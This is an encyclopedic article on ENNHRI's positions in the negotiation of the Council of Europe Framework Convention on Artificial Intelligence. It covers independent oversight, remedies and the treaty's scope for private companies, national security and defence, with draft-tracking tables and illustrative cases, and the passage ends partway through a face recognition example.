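# ENNHRI's positions on the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

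## ENNHRI and the drafting of the treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Framework Convention, treaty number 225) is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it aims to protect. Governments negotiated it in Strasbourg from 2022 and adopted it in May 2024. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) took part in the talks as an observer without a vote. Its members are the official watchdogs that European states create to protect human rights at home. ENNHRI wanted stronger and more independent oversight than the drafts offered. According to its Irish member, it also wanted equal coverage of private companies, national security and defence.

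### National human rights institutions and their network

A national human rights institution (NHRI) is an independent public body that a state establishes by constitution or law to protect and promote human rights. This arrangement is awkward because the state funds the institution and is also the main target of its criticism. Most NHRIs advise on legislation, publish reports and monitor how their government implements its human rights treaties. Some also take complaints from individuals. On artificial intelligence, the *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists legal work on complaints, guidance for businesses that develop AI systems, and work with governments to map where public authorities use such systems.

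The standard for such bodies is the Paris Principles, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1993. Under the Principles, an NHRI needs a founding text in the constitution or statute and a mandate as broad as possible. Its membership should reflect the different parts of society. It must have enough money of its own to be independent of the government, and its members need a secure term of office. It must be free to take up any matter within its mandate without a minister's referral. The power to hear individual complaints is optional. A committee of the institutions' global alliance reviews each NHRI against the Principles and grants "A" status for full compliance or "B" for partial compliance.

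The Council of Europe has its own standard, Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)1, in which its Committee of Ministers urged member states to develop and strengthen "effective, pluralist and independent" NHRIs. The recommendation is not binding, but it was useful to ENNHRI in the treaty talks because the same governments had already approved its text on independence.

ENNHRI has over 40 members, a general assembly, a board and a permanent secretariat under a secretary-general. Better World Info's *European Network of National Human Rights Institutions*, a directory of links, also lists a working group on artificial intelligence. The network speaks "on behalf of our members" in its statements and issues common positions, which the members can then take to their own governments. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission did this during the negotiations, in letters to the responsible ministry in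 Dublin.

Campaign groups wanted influence over the same treaty, and some, such as Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Human Rights Watch, also had observer seats. These groups answer to their own boards and supporters, while ENNHRI's members have legal mandates, and ENNHRI describes its members as a bridge between government and civil society. Its members could also end up checking compliance with the treaty in their own countries. ENNHRI and Equinet said the national supervisory mechanism would "share the same institutional space" as their members, and they welcomed a draft that let states designate existing bodies, including those members, as supervisory authorities. This position gives ENNHRI expertise that few campaign groups can match, but also a stake in its own advice about how much power and money those authorities should receive.

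Equinet, the European Network of Equality Bodies, is the network most similar to ENNHRI. Its members are also public authorities, but they have a narrower field. They promote equality, monitor how states apply anti-discrimination law and help victims of discrimination. Equinet counted 47 members in the 2023 statement and 48, from 38 states, by March 2024 (Equinet 2024). In some countries, such as Ireland, one institution is both the equality body and the national human rights institution. Without any overlap, the two networks would have nearly ninety members in total, but the joint statement was made on behalf of "over 60" bodies, so the overlap must be large.

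### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation based in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. Penninckx (2023), in *Council of Europe AI policies*, counts 46 member states and names the European Court of Human Rights as its best-known mechanism. Its members include all 27 EU countries and others such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. The EU can pass laws, such as its AI Act, that apply directly to companies and public bodies in its member states. The Council of Europe cannot pass such laws, but it drafts treaties, which bind only those that choose to ratify them. States outside Europe can also join the Framework Convention.

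The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers represents the member governments and adopts treaties. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) consists of members of national parliaments. Under the usual procedure, PACE must give its opinion on a draft treaty before the Committee adopts it, but the Committee does not have to follow that opinion.

A framework convention lays down principles and general duties and leaves much of the detail to national law. A Party, meaning a state or the European Union once it has ratified and the treaty is in force, must have laws or other measures that give effect to those principles. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists them:

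- human dignity and autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and data protection
- reliability
- safe innovation

The Council of Europe treaty also contains more concrete duties, including remedies, notice to people who are dealing with an AI system, and assessments of risk and impact. Its preamble allows for further instruments to supplement the treaty on specific issues.

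There was disagreement about how much detail to leave out of the treaty. Switzerland, commenting on the first draft, wanted states to have "as much leeway as possible in designing national mechanisms". There is a good case for that in a treaty meant for countries with very different legal systems, but it also means that two Parties can ratify the same text and do quite different things. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, made this objection as the last round of talks opened in March 2024. It accepted the need for some flexibility but thought the draft so general and declaratory that states would inevitably apply it in divergent ways. ENNHRI's push for precise wording on oversight fits with the EDPS's view.

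### From CAHAI to Vilnius

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) did the preparatory work. It met from 2019 to 2021 and examined whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. In December 2021 it adopted a paper on the possible elements of such a framework. ENNHRI later cited that paper when objecting to drafts that offered less than the paper had proposed.

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) then took over, with instructions to negotiate the legal text. It first met on 4–6 April 2022. Its chair proposed a "zero draft", which reached delegations by that summer, and the secretariat gathered the replies in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), a restricted document of 8 September. Japan called more than a dozen paragraphs too ambitious and doubted that states could implement them. Türkiye thought the draft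 too high-level for a binding treaty and wanted CAHAI's more detailed work restored. ENNHRI sent about thirteen pages of comments, more than any state.

Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a Euractiv report that in August 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, the European Commission told EU governments to hold off from the treaty talks. In November the Commission obtained a mandate to negotiate for the EU on matters within the EU's exclusive competence. An NHRI in an EU country that lobbied its own ministry was therefore, on some questions, lobbying a government that was no longer negotiating them.

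Three drafts became public in 2023. The Council of Europe's *Revised zero draft (framework) convention on Artificial Intelligence Human Rights* (2023), dated 6 January, was published after a CAI decision in February. A consolidated working draft followed in July, after the first reading, and contained both provisions that delegations had provisionally agreed and new proposals from the chair. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December, recorded the outcome of the second reading, but every provision was still open to reservations from the delegations.

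CAI finished the text at its tenth meeting, on 11–14 March 2024. PACE gave its opinion in April and proposed amendments. On 30 April the Ministers' Deputies, the ambassadors who do the Committee of Ministers' regular work, approved the draft, and on 17 May the ministers adopted it. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. CAI then developed a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, the committee's mandate ended in 2025 and a new steering committee on digital technologies succeeded it.

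### What an observer could do

Each of the 46 member states had one vote in CAI, while other participants, including PACE, the European Union and the United States, had none. The terms of reference that Digital Watch reproduces list ENNHRI as an observer, which allowed it to send representatives to meetings. The other observers included Israel, technology companies and many civil society and professional organisations.

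ENNHRI could also comment in writing, and it responded to the zero draft by editing the articles themselves. It proposed changing "appropriate" consultation on uses of AI to "meaningful and inclusive" consultation. It also proposed replacing a loose "Consultation of the Parties" with a committee, a point it raised again in 2023. Equinet, an observer since January 2023, commented on oversight at the plenary that February, according to its *Safeguarding equality in Europe*. After the final plenary, Equinet wrote critical observations for inclusion in the meeting's list of decisions. Governments were not obliged to act on either organisation's comments.

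Observers were excluded from the drafting group. The *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), dated 28 January, describes its signatories as observers "that are not part of the drafting group". According to Statewatch, again citing Euractiv, the United States asked for a closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. CAI reportedly took no formal decision on the request, but the secretariat recorded one in the minutes. Euractiv's claim that Washington pressured the secretariat relies on anonymous sources, so it deserves some caution. The exclusion itself is better supported, since the excluded organisations described it in their own statement.

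ENNHRI was probably also excluded from the closed meetings, though no account names it. Both accounts mention only civil society, and the secretariat had filed ENNHRI's comments on the zero draft under Council of Europe committees and bodies, separately from those of the campaign groups. But the terms of reference gave ENNHRI the same observer status as Access Now. The rule was designed to keep national positions private, so it would have made little sense to exempt a network of watchdogs whose job is to criticise governments.

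As an observer, ENNHRI could not vote in the plenary, but it could pass on information for national institutions to raise with their governments. In its *Further Observations* (2024), a letter of 22 February, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission told the ministry that it had learned through ENNHRI and Equinet of a risk that the treaty would leave out private bodies. The news came from the January plenary, and one plenary remained. The Commission pointed the ministry to ENNHRI's recommendation that the treaty cover private bodies, and asked the ministry to keep it informed.

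ENNHRI had another channel to the drafting through the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, whose office also took part in CAI without a vote. On 30–31 March 2023 the then Commissioner, Dunja Mijatović, met heads and senior staff of NHRIs and equality bodies in Amsterdam. ENNHRI's secretary-general, Debbie Kohner, co-moderated a session there on these bodies' role in relation to AI. The joint statement on oversight reached CAI that spring.

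### ENNHRI's documents on the treaty

The table also includes ENNHRI's comments on the Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence, a guide for officials that the Council of Europe was drafting in 2025 and that discusses the treaty. The comments appear in two Council of Europe collections, both titled *Compilation of comments received on the draft Handbook on human rights* (2025), one dated 3 February and a fuller one dated 28 March.

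The descriptions of the three texts from December 2023 to May 2024 come from letters by the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, an ENNHRI member. The second letter is its *Further Observations* (2024) of 16 May. The Commission's summaries may be less precise than ENNHRI's own wording. The December date comes from the common position's file address.

| Date | Document | Addressee | Provisions covered |
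|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2022 | Comments on the zero draft | CAI | Edits to the articles, including public consultation, amendments and disputes |
| April 2023 | Joint statement with Equinet | CAI plenary | Draft Chapter VII, on national and Council of Europe oversight |
| December 2023 | Updated common position on the draft | Not specified | Scope, including private bodies |
| March 2024 | Statement of concern | Not specified | Human rights safeguards in CAI's final draft |
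| May 2024 | Call to support PACE's amendments | Council of Europe member states | Private sector; national security and defence; bans; oversight powers; human review; whistleblowers |
| February 2025 | Comments on the draft Handbook | Drafting group on human rights and AI | Handbook chapters I and III |
| March 2025 | Further comments on the draft Handbook | Drafting group on human rights and AI | Handbook chapters I to III |
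| Undated | Article, "How the Council of Europe's Artificial Intelligence Convention can safeguard human rights" | General readers | None named in the title |

The May 2024 call had the least chance of success because ENNHRI was asking governments to reopen a text that their ambassadors had approved on 30 April, after two years of negotiation. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission passed the six points on to its ministry on 16 May, the day before the ministers were due to adopt the treaty.

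## Independent oversight and remedies

ENNHRI and Equinet addressed oversight in their April 2023 joint statement on draft Chapter VII, telling CAI that the draft articles did too little to ensure that AI systems comply with human rights obligations.

### What the two networks asked for

ENNHRI and Equinet began by welcoming parts of the draft. It let states designate one or more existing bodies as supervisory authorities and required these authorities to be independent and impartial. It also left the powers of other authorities intact, so a new AI supervisor could not displace an existing watchdog.

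The networks' main concern was that the authorities needed stronger powers. At a minimum, they wanted each authority to be able to investigate, intervene, handle individual complaints and issue decisions on violations of the treaty. They also wanted it to be able, "as appropriate", to impose administrative sanctions (penalties, such as fines, that a public body can impose itself). They argued that an authority without these powers could not give effect to the treaty's provisions on accountability and redress.

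They also wanted the official commentary to state that authorities need access to all necessary information, including source code, under strict confidentiality. According to Equinet, participants at the Amsterdam meeting in March 2023 had described a lack of access to information about automated decision-making, including in public institutions.

The networks asked for supervisory authorities to have adequate resources and "formal and functional independence", meaning independence in both legal status and daily work. An authority that identified a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law should have a duty to inform and consult the existing human rights bodies. States should consult civil society, experts and affected people before choosing an authority, and the authority should involve them in its work.

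At the Council of Europe level, the networks proposed a Committee of the Parties instead of a Conference. Each Party could send someone from its government or its supervisory authority, and Council of Europe members that had not ratified could attend as observers. A standing subgroup of NHRIs, equality bodies, researchers, developers and civil society would advise the Committee. The networks also wanted the Committee to have the power to monitor and report on whether Parties met their obligations.

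### Why they chose these models

ENNHRI and Equinet took most of their proposals on oversight and remedies from three earlier texts and presented them as in line with existing obligations and good practice. This was probably tactical too, since a government would find it harder to call a rule unworkable if it had accepted it elsewhere.

The closest model was the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018), the modernised data protection treaty. Its Article 15 requires each Party to have one or more authorities with powers of investigation and intervention. It also covers complaints, independence and resources, and allows appeals to the courts. According to the explanatory report, the minimum powers also include issuing decisions on violations, which may involve fines. The networks list nearly the same powers and, like the report, link effective powers to an authority's ability to provide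 a remedy. They borrowed the composition of their proposed Committee from paragraph 155 of the report.

The EU AI Act was still a proposal in April 2023, but EU governments had already agreed a common position on it. The joint statement noted that this position included a complaints mechanism linked to national supervisory authorities. The networks could therefore ask those governments to support a similar mechanism in the Council of Europe convention.

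The idea of a Committee came from CAHAI's preparatory work, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), which recommended a "committee of the parties" modelled on other Council of Europe treaties. CAHAI was more cautious about national authorities. It thought negotiators should consider provisions on their powers, independence and resources, but did not list the powers. Campaign groups had asked in the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* for CAHAI's paper to be the baseline for the treaty. That baseline would have supported the request for a Committee, but support for the power to impose sanctions had to come from Convention 108+.

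### How the drafts changed

Between January and July 2023, the oversight provision came to cover more of the treaty but became less specific about which bodies would carry out oversight. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) required each Party to establish or designate "national supervisory authorities", mainly to supervise risk and impact assessments, but did not list their powers.

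The networks were apparently responding to a version later than the January draft. They objected to a "Conference of the Parties", where the January draft had a "Consultation of the Parties". They also welcomed a clause on other authorities' powers that was not in the January draft. According to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, Chapter VII was on the agenda of CAI's plenary on 1–3 February, so the new wording may date from that meeting.

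In the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023), CAI's chair replaced "supervisory authorities" with "effective mechanisms". These mechanisms would oversee the whole treaty and have "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". The chair also proposed that Parties promote cooperation between them and existing human rights structures, "where practicable". ENNHRI and Equinet had asked for a cooperation framework three months earlier and may have influenced this clause, but the timing is the only evidence.

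The oversight article in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), from December, had no square brackets, which drafters use to mark unsettled wording. The version that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted in May is almost identical.

The provisions on remedies changed more. The January 2023 draft required states to ensure redress for "unlawful harm or damage" to human rights, and a right to human review where an AI system took or substantially informed a decision affecting those rights. The July draft provided for "effective remedies" for human rights violations but replaced the right to human review with general procedural guarantees. In December, negotiators were considering a right to complain to the oversight mechanism, and the draft still recognised "the importance of human review".

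The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), which CAI completed in March, omitted both. People could now complain to "competent authorities" of each state's choosing. States had to provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required" by their international obligations. ENNHRI called in May for support for PACE's amendments, but the ministers adopted the March wording of these articles with only minor edits.

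Follow-up among the Parties became somewhat stronger during the negotiations. The January draft provided for consultations at which Parties could identify problems and give opinions on interpretation. By December, the negotiators had added cooperation with stakeholders, including public hearings. The March draft introduced a duty to report, and the final Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

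The table tracks the requests in the joint statement through the drafts. The numbers refer to articles. "Partly met" means the final text provides some of what the networks requested, in weaker terms or at each Party's choice.

| Request | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent authorities, with specific safeguards | 29(3): independence only | 25(2): independence only | 26(2): independence only | 26(2): independence only | Partly met |
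| Option to designate existing bodies | 29(1) | 25(1) | 26(1) | 26(1) | Met |
| Adequate resources | 29(2) | 25(2) | 26(2) | 26(2) | Met |
| Powers to investigate and intervene | None listed | 25(2): "necessary powers" | 26(2): "necessary powers" | 26(2): "necessary powers" | Partly met |
| Power to handle individual complaints | None listed | None listed | 14(c): bracketed option | 14(2)(c): complaint to "competent authorities" | Partly met |
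| Power to issue decisions and impose sanctions | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed | Not met |
| Access to information, including source code | None for authorities | 13(a): records of use | 14(a): records of use | 14(2)(a): "relevant information" | Partly met |
| Duty to inform and consult human rights bodies | None | 25(4): promote cooperation | 26(4): promote cooperation | 26(4): promote cooperation | Partly met |
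| Stakeholder involvement in national oversight | None | None | None | None | Not met |
| Committee of the Parties | 27: Consultation | 23: Conference | 24: Conference | 23: Conference | Not met |
| Seats open to supervisory authorities | Not specified | Not specified | 24(1): "representatives of the Parties" | 23(1): "representatives of the Parties" | Partly met |
| Observer seats for member states outside the treaty | None | None | None | None | Not met |
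| Standing advisory subgroup | None | None | 24(2)(f): hearings | 23(2)(f): hearings | Not met |
| Power to monitor and report on compliance | 27(1)(a): identify problems | 23(1)(a): identify problems | 24(2)(a): identify problems | 23(2)(a) and 24: identify problems; Parties report on themselves | Partly met |

The ratings for powers involve some judgement. "Necessary powers" probably includes investigation, since it is hard to see how a body could oversee compliance without it. But a body could oversee compliance and publish its findings without issuing binding decisions or fines, and a Party could reasonably claim that this satisfies Article 26.

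The reporting duty is also weak because the treaty does not assign anyone to check the reports. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a single Party could block a rigorous review process. The Conference can make specific but non-binding recommendations on how to apply the treaty. By contrast, Convention 108+ allows its Committee to give opinions on the level of compliance through a public procedure.

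### The case for looser wording

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report (2024) contains the main defence of the final wording. According to the report, AI is in use almost everywhere, and every Party already has regulators and human rights bodies for particular sectors. Parties should therefore review these bodies, then decide whether to adapt them or create new ones. This approach has practical advantages, because a medical regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a new AI authority would, and a second supervisor could duplicate or contradict its work.

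But this argument concerns which bodies should do the work, and ENNHRI and Equinet largely agreed with it. They had welcomed the option of designating several existing bodies and had themselves warned against duplication. A state could have kept all its sectoral regulators and still given each one the same minimum powers, so the variety of regulators does not explain why the treaty does not list those powers.

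Differences between legal systems are a better reason for caution. Switzerland had asked for leeway in designing national mechanisms, and in some countries only a court can impose a penalty. The explanatory report to Convention 108+ addresses this by allowing the authority to propose a sanction and a court to impose it. The networks' phrase "as appropriate" also left room for such arrangements.

Flexibility also made it easier for countries outside Europe to join. CAHAI had recommended a text that such states could accept, partly because AI companies and researchers work across borders. It cited the original data protection treaty, Convention 108, which had 55 Parties, many from outside the Council of Europe. However, the rules on supervisory authorities were originally in a separate additional protocol, so a state could join Convention 108 without accepting them. Its membership therefore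 gives ENNHRI only limited evidence that a treaty with strong supervisory authorities can attract members worldwide. A detailed list of powers might well have deterred some states from joining the AI treaty. ENNHRI's requests carried this risk, which the joint statement did not address.

The case for flexibility on independence is weak. Under the Explanatory Report, oversight bodies need a "sufficient degree of distance" from those they supervise, but their functions may still be "embedded within particular government bodies". An office in a digital ministry could therefore supervise AI in the welfare ministry. It may have good access and technical staff, but the same government sets its budget and appoints its head. ENNHRI and Equinet had asked for formal independence to avoid this. The report mentions NHRIs and equality bodies as existing specialised mechanisms, but Parties do not have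 to assign them oversight.

The Explanatory Report also states that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights. This helps explain why a free-standing right to human review was dropped, but it is less relevant to ENNHRI's requests on oversight, which mainly concerned powers to enforce existing rights.

### Example: a refused welfare benefit

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit. An AI system marks her application as a likely false claim, and a caseworker refuses it on that basis. She suspects that the system treats people with her condition unfairly.

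Under ENNHRI's model, a person affected by an agency's AI system could complain directly to a supervisory authority, which might be their country's equality body or NHRI. The authority could investigate the agency and examine its records and the system's source code. If it found signs of wider discrimination, it would have to inform and consult the existing human rights bodies. It could then decide whether the agency had violated the treaty and, where national law allowed, impose a fine.

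She would then have an official finding but might still not have her benefit. The joint statement did not explicitly ask for a power to overturn individual decisions or award payments. "Intervention" might include an order to reconsider her case. If it did not, she would need to take the finding to a court or tribunal.

The final treaty also applies to her case, because the benefits agency is a public authority. The Explanatory Report lists welfare benefits among the areas where using AI could lead to human rights violations. But her remedies depend heavily on national law. Article 14 guarantees an effective possibility of complaining to "competent authorities". Her state could choose the Article 26 oversight body to hear her complaint, or it could send her to an ombudsman or an appeals tribunal instead.

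She must also be able to get enough information to contest the refusal, but only if the system could "significantly affect" human rights and had "substantially informed" the decision. The Explanatory Report leaves both tests to the state. It also permits exceptions for important public interests, and an agency might use one to keep its fraud-detection methods secret. Article 15's rule on notice probably would not help her, because it covers people who interact with an AI system and she dealt only with a caseworker.

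Whether another person must review the refusal is less clear. Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees" where AI significantly affects human rights, and according to the Explanatory Report these should include human oversight, for example through review before or after a decision. But the report is not binding, and Amoroso concludes in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* that it cannot be an authoritative source of legal obligations. The January 2023 draft would have given her a clearer claim to human review, although it also allowed states to restrict that right by law where necessary and proportionate.

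She might do as well under the final treaty in a country with a good welfare tribunal, or better, because a tribunal can often award the benefit itself. She would lose most in a country where appeals are slow or expensive and no independent body can inspect the system. ENNHRI's model would have required that country to give an authority the power to investigate her complaint and rule on it, whereas under the final text the country could let her complain to an office that has neither power.

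## Private companies, national security and defence

The woman refused a disability benefit could rely on the treaty because a public agency had refused her. If a private insurer had refused her, her protection would have depended on a choice her government makes under Article 3, which sets the treaty's scope. The treaty might not have covered an intelligence service at all. In a Council of Europe report of April 2024, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, PACE's rapporteur on the draft, described Article 3 as the most disputed provision of the negotiations.

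### How Article 3 works

The Council of Europe (2024) adopted a text that requires each Party to apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by "private actors acting on their behalf". According to the Explanatory Report, public authorities include every kind of public-law body, from supranational to municipal. Private actors working under a public contract are also covered. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to the general rules on when a state is responsible for a private body's conduct. She expects disputes over what counts as acting on a state's behalf.

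For all other private actors, a Party must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's object and purpose. It can do so by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the principles, remedies and risk management duties, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. The Explanatory Report allows for voluntary measures and does not necessarily require new legislation. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in law, since both require a Party to take measures. They could still differ a great deal in practice, because a Party that applies the chapters must give people a way to complain about a company's system, while one that takes other measures could rely on an industry code.

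A Party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", "with the understanding that" these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. Parties must report on how they deal with public authorities and companies, but Ævarsdóttir noted that they do not have to report on their use of the security exemption.

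Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" without any such condition. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### From the December 2023 options to the final text

The earliest drafts covered companies directly. Statewatch read the zero draft as applying only to the public sector, but Stoyanova cites a clause in it that expressly included private actors. The July 2023 draft dropped direct regulation of companies. By December the negotiators had several competing proposals, which the table compares with the adopted text.

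| Subject | Proposals in December 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | A: same coverage as public bodies. B: "appropriate steps" for private entities. C: same coverage in principle, but Parties address private risks "progressively" | Each Party chooses between applying Chapters II to VI and "other appropriate measures" |
| National security | A and A2: no duty to apply the treaty to protecting "essential" interests, if the activities comply with international law. B: no limit on measures that a Party "determines are necessary", consistent with international law. C: Parties may restrict provisions where necessary and lawful | No duty to apply the treaty to activities "related to" protecting security interests, "with the understanding that" they comply with international law |
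| National defence | One proposal: exclude AI systems used for defence purposes | Exclude "matters relating to national defence" |

On companies, Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A. The draft sent out before the final plenary added opt-out clauses that let states exclude private entities. She would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because full coverage would have remained the default. The drafting group then replaced the opt-out with a free choice for every Party, a change that by her account the plenary did not meaningfully discuss. The EU may have tried to prevent this. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) cites a Euractiv report from January that the EU was preparing to push back against a private sector carve-out.

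The final security clause is closest to Option A in the Council of Europe's December draft, but looser. It drops the word "essential" and requires only that activities be "related to" protecting security. The draft exempted activities "if" they complied with international law, so a Party whose surveillance broke human rights law would have lost the exemption. The final clause instead uses the phrase "with the understanding that", which can support the same reading, but less clearly.

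### What ENNHRI asked for

ENNHRI wanted the treaty to cover companies and public bodies equally. According to the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Letter to the Artificial Intelligence and Future Manufacturing Unit* (2024), ENNHRI's common position of December 2023 relied partly on the instructions given to CAI. The Committee of Ministers had asked for a "transversal" instrument, or one that cuts across sectors, and CAHAI had recommended covering both public and private actors.

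ENNHRI repeated the request in a statement on 14 March 2024, at the end of CAI's final plenary. In the statement, reproduced in Ævarsdóttir's Council of Europe report, ENNHRI cited two Committee of Ministers recommendations, one on algorithmic systems and one on freedom of expression. It warned that treating the private sector separately, including through non-binding regulation, "creates an important protection gap".

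In its February 2025 comments on the draft Handbook, ENNHRI called the private sector "a central actor" in AI. It cited the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard under which states must protect people from corporate abuse and companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights. ENNHRI was supporting the Handbook's coverage of business and was not trying to reopen Article 3.

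The recommendations and the Guiding Principles show that governments had already accepted the idea of corporate responsibility, but they do not oblige a state to extend a treaty to companies. PACE had a firmer legal argument, based on European Court of Human Rights rulings that states must protect people against abuses by private actors as well as refrain from abuses themselves. ENNHRI did not use this argument in its March statement.

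In its March statement, ENNHRI asked for the treaty to "equally include" AI systems used for national security. It was concerned about surveillance, data collection and decisions aimed at perceived threats, and listed privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of assembly among the rights at risk. But it accepted that national security could justify restrictions under the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) and its UN equivalent, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). It therefore wanted the treaty to cover security agencies but allow justified exceptions.

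The March statement did not mention defence. ENNHRI added the subject in its May call to governments, according to the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Letter to DETE on AI Convention* (2024), probably because PACE had by then proposed an amendment to delete the defence exclusion. The amendment would instead let Parties restrict the treaty's provisions where necessary for security or defence, in line with international law.

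The same call included a request for equal coverage of companies, but PACE had proposed no amendment on this that governments could support. Ævarsdóttir thought reopening the compromise was unrealistic. PACE instead urged Council of Europe members to declare that they would apply the convention fully to companies.

### The dispute over companies

Governments did not publish their reasons for resisting direct coverage of private companies, and in April 2025 CAI's secretariat told Stoyanova that their negotiating positions were not publicly accessible. According to Global Partners Digital's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), leaks and press commentary suggested that the resistance came from several states, primarily the United States. The United Kingdom may have had similar views. Statewatch notes that the UK's comments on the zero draft did not ask for private companies to be covered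 and raised concerns about innovation and unnecessary burdens. But British officials wrote those comments between two administrations, so they may not represent a settled policy.

As with oversight, the best argument for flexibility is that more countries might join. A state without a general AI law might have to pass one before it could apply the treaty to companies, and the treaty allows only one reservation, for federal states. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes a common pattern in which stricter human rights treaties attract fewer ratifications. Losing the United States would matter especially because many of the largest AI developers are American. A weaker duty that the United States accepts could protect more people than a strong one it rejects. CAHAI had also warned that detailed obligations might be premature and that rigid rules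 could obstruct innovation.

Mijatović, the Commissioner for Human Rights, took the opposite view in a Council of Europe statement of 13 March 2024. She wanted the treaty to require a legal framework that protects people from all human rights violations by public or private bodies. In April, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole" in its *Opinion 303* (2024). The Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, signed AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), which called for equal coverage of the public and private sectors.

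In a letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, campaigners made the more practical suggestion that, if American law was the obstacle, the United States should take an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. This answers the argument about ratification well. The Council of Europe's members already had duties under the ECHR to protect people from abuse by private actors, so they had the least need for a choice. But an opt-out would have singled out the United States, and it is unclear whether the US government would have accepted that.

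How much harm the compromise does in Europe depends on what governments declare. Norway has chosen to apply the treaty in full to private actors, and the European Commission (2025) has drafted a declaration that would commit the EU to implementing the treaty's principles for private actors through EU law.

### The dispute over security and defence

There is even less public evidence of why states wanted security left out, but secrecy is an obvious reason. An intelligence service cannot tell suspects how it is watching them, even though the treaty's rules on informing affected people might require it to. EU governments also had a reason to keep the treaty in line with the AI Act, which excludes national security too. Supporters of the exemption could also argue that it takes away no human rights, because the treaty is not meant to create new ones. States had a further reason to leave out defence,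 because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence matters.

In *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, the Conference of INGOs (CINGO) answered the argument about existing rights by pointing out that countries that join the treaty from outside the Council of Europe are not bound by the ECHR. It therefore wanted the treaty either to omit national security or to treat it only as a ground for restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Mijatović wanted the same tests for any exemption. Many non-European states are bound by the ICCPR, so their security services are still subject to human rights law, but the exemption frees them from the treaty's more specific duties, such as risk assessment.

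Ævarsdóttir answered the secrecy argument well by pointing out that Convention 108+ already applies to data processing for national security, with exceptions. A treaty can therefore cover intelligence services without forcing them to reveal their methods. She acknowledged the Statute's limit on defence, but noted that the ECHR can apply to military activities. The Statute is a better reason for excluding defence than any the states had for excluding national security, though PACE still adopted a report on AI in defence.

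Czechia accepted the exemption but did not want officials to read it broadly. In its 2025 comments on the draft Handbook, it asked for a sentence stating that security activities must comply with international law, particularly the ECHR and the European Social Charter, to avoid giving the "false impression that public authorities have a free hand".

### Example: one face recognition product, three users

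Suppose a company sells the same face recognition product to a police force, a supermarket chain and an intelligence service. All three are in a Council of Europe country that has ratified the treaty. Each uses it to compare faces on camera with a watchlist, and each wrongly matches the same man.

The treaty applies in full when the police use face recognition to stop and search someone, including where they pay a contractor to run the system. The state must have measures to protect the person's data, prevent discrimination and assess the system's risks, with testing before first use where appropriate. The person must also be able to complain. The state does not have to ban this use of face recognition, but if it considers the use incompatible with human rights, it must assess the need for a ban or other measures.

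The ECHR also applies to the police. The draft Handbook stated that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet addressed AI's impact on human rights. ENNHRI corrected this by citing *Glukhin v. Russia*. In that case, the Court found in 2023 that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to private life and freedom of expression. Police had used face recognition to identify him and find him in the Moscow metro.

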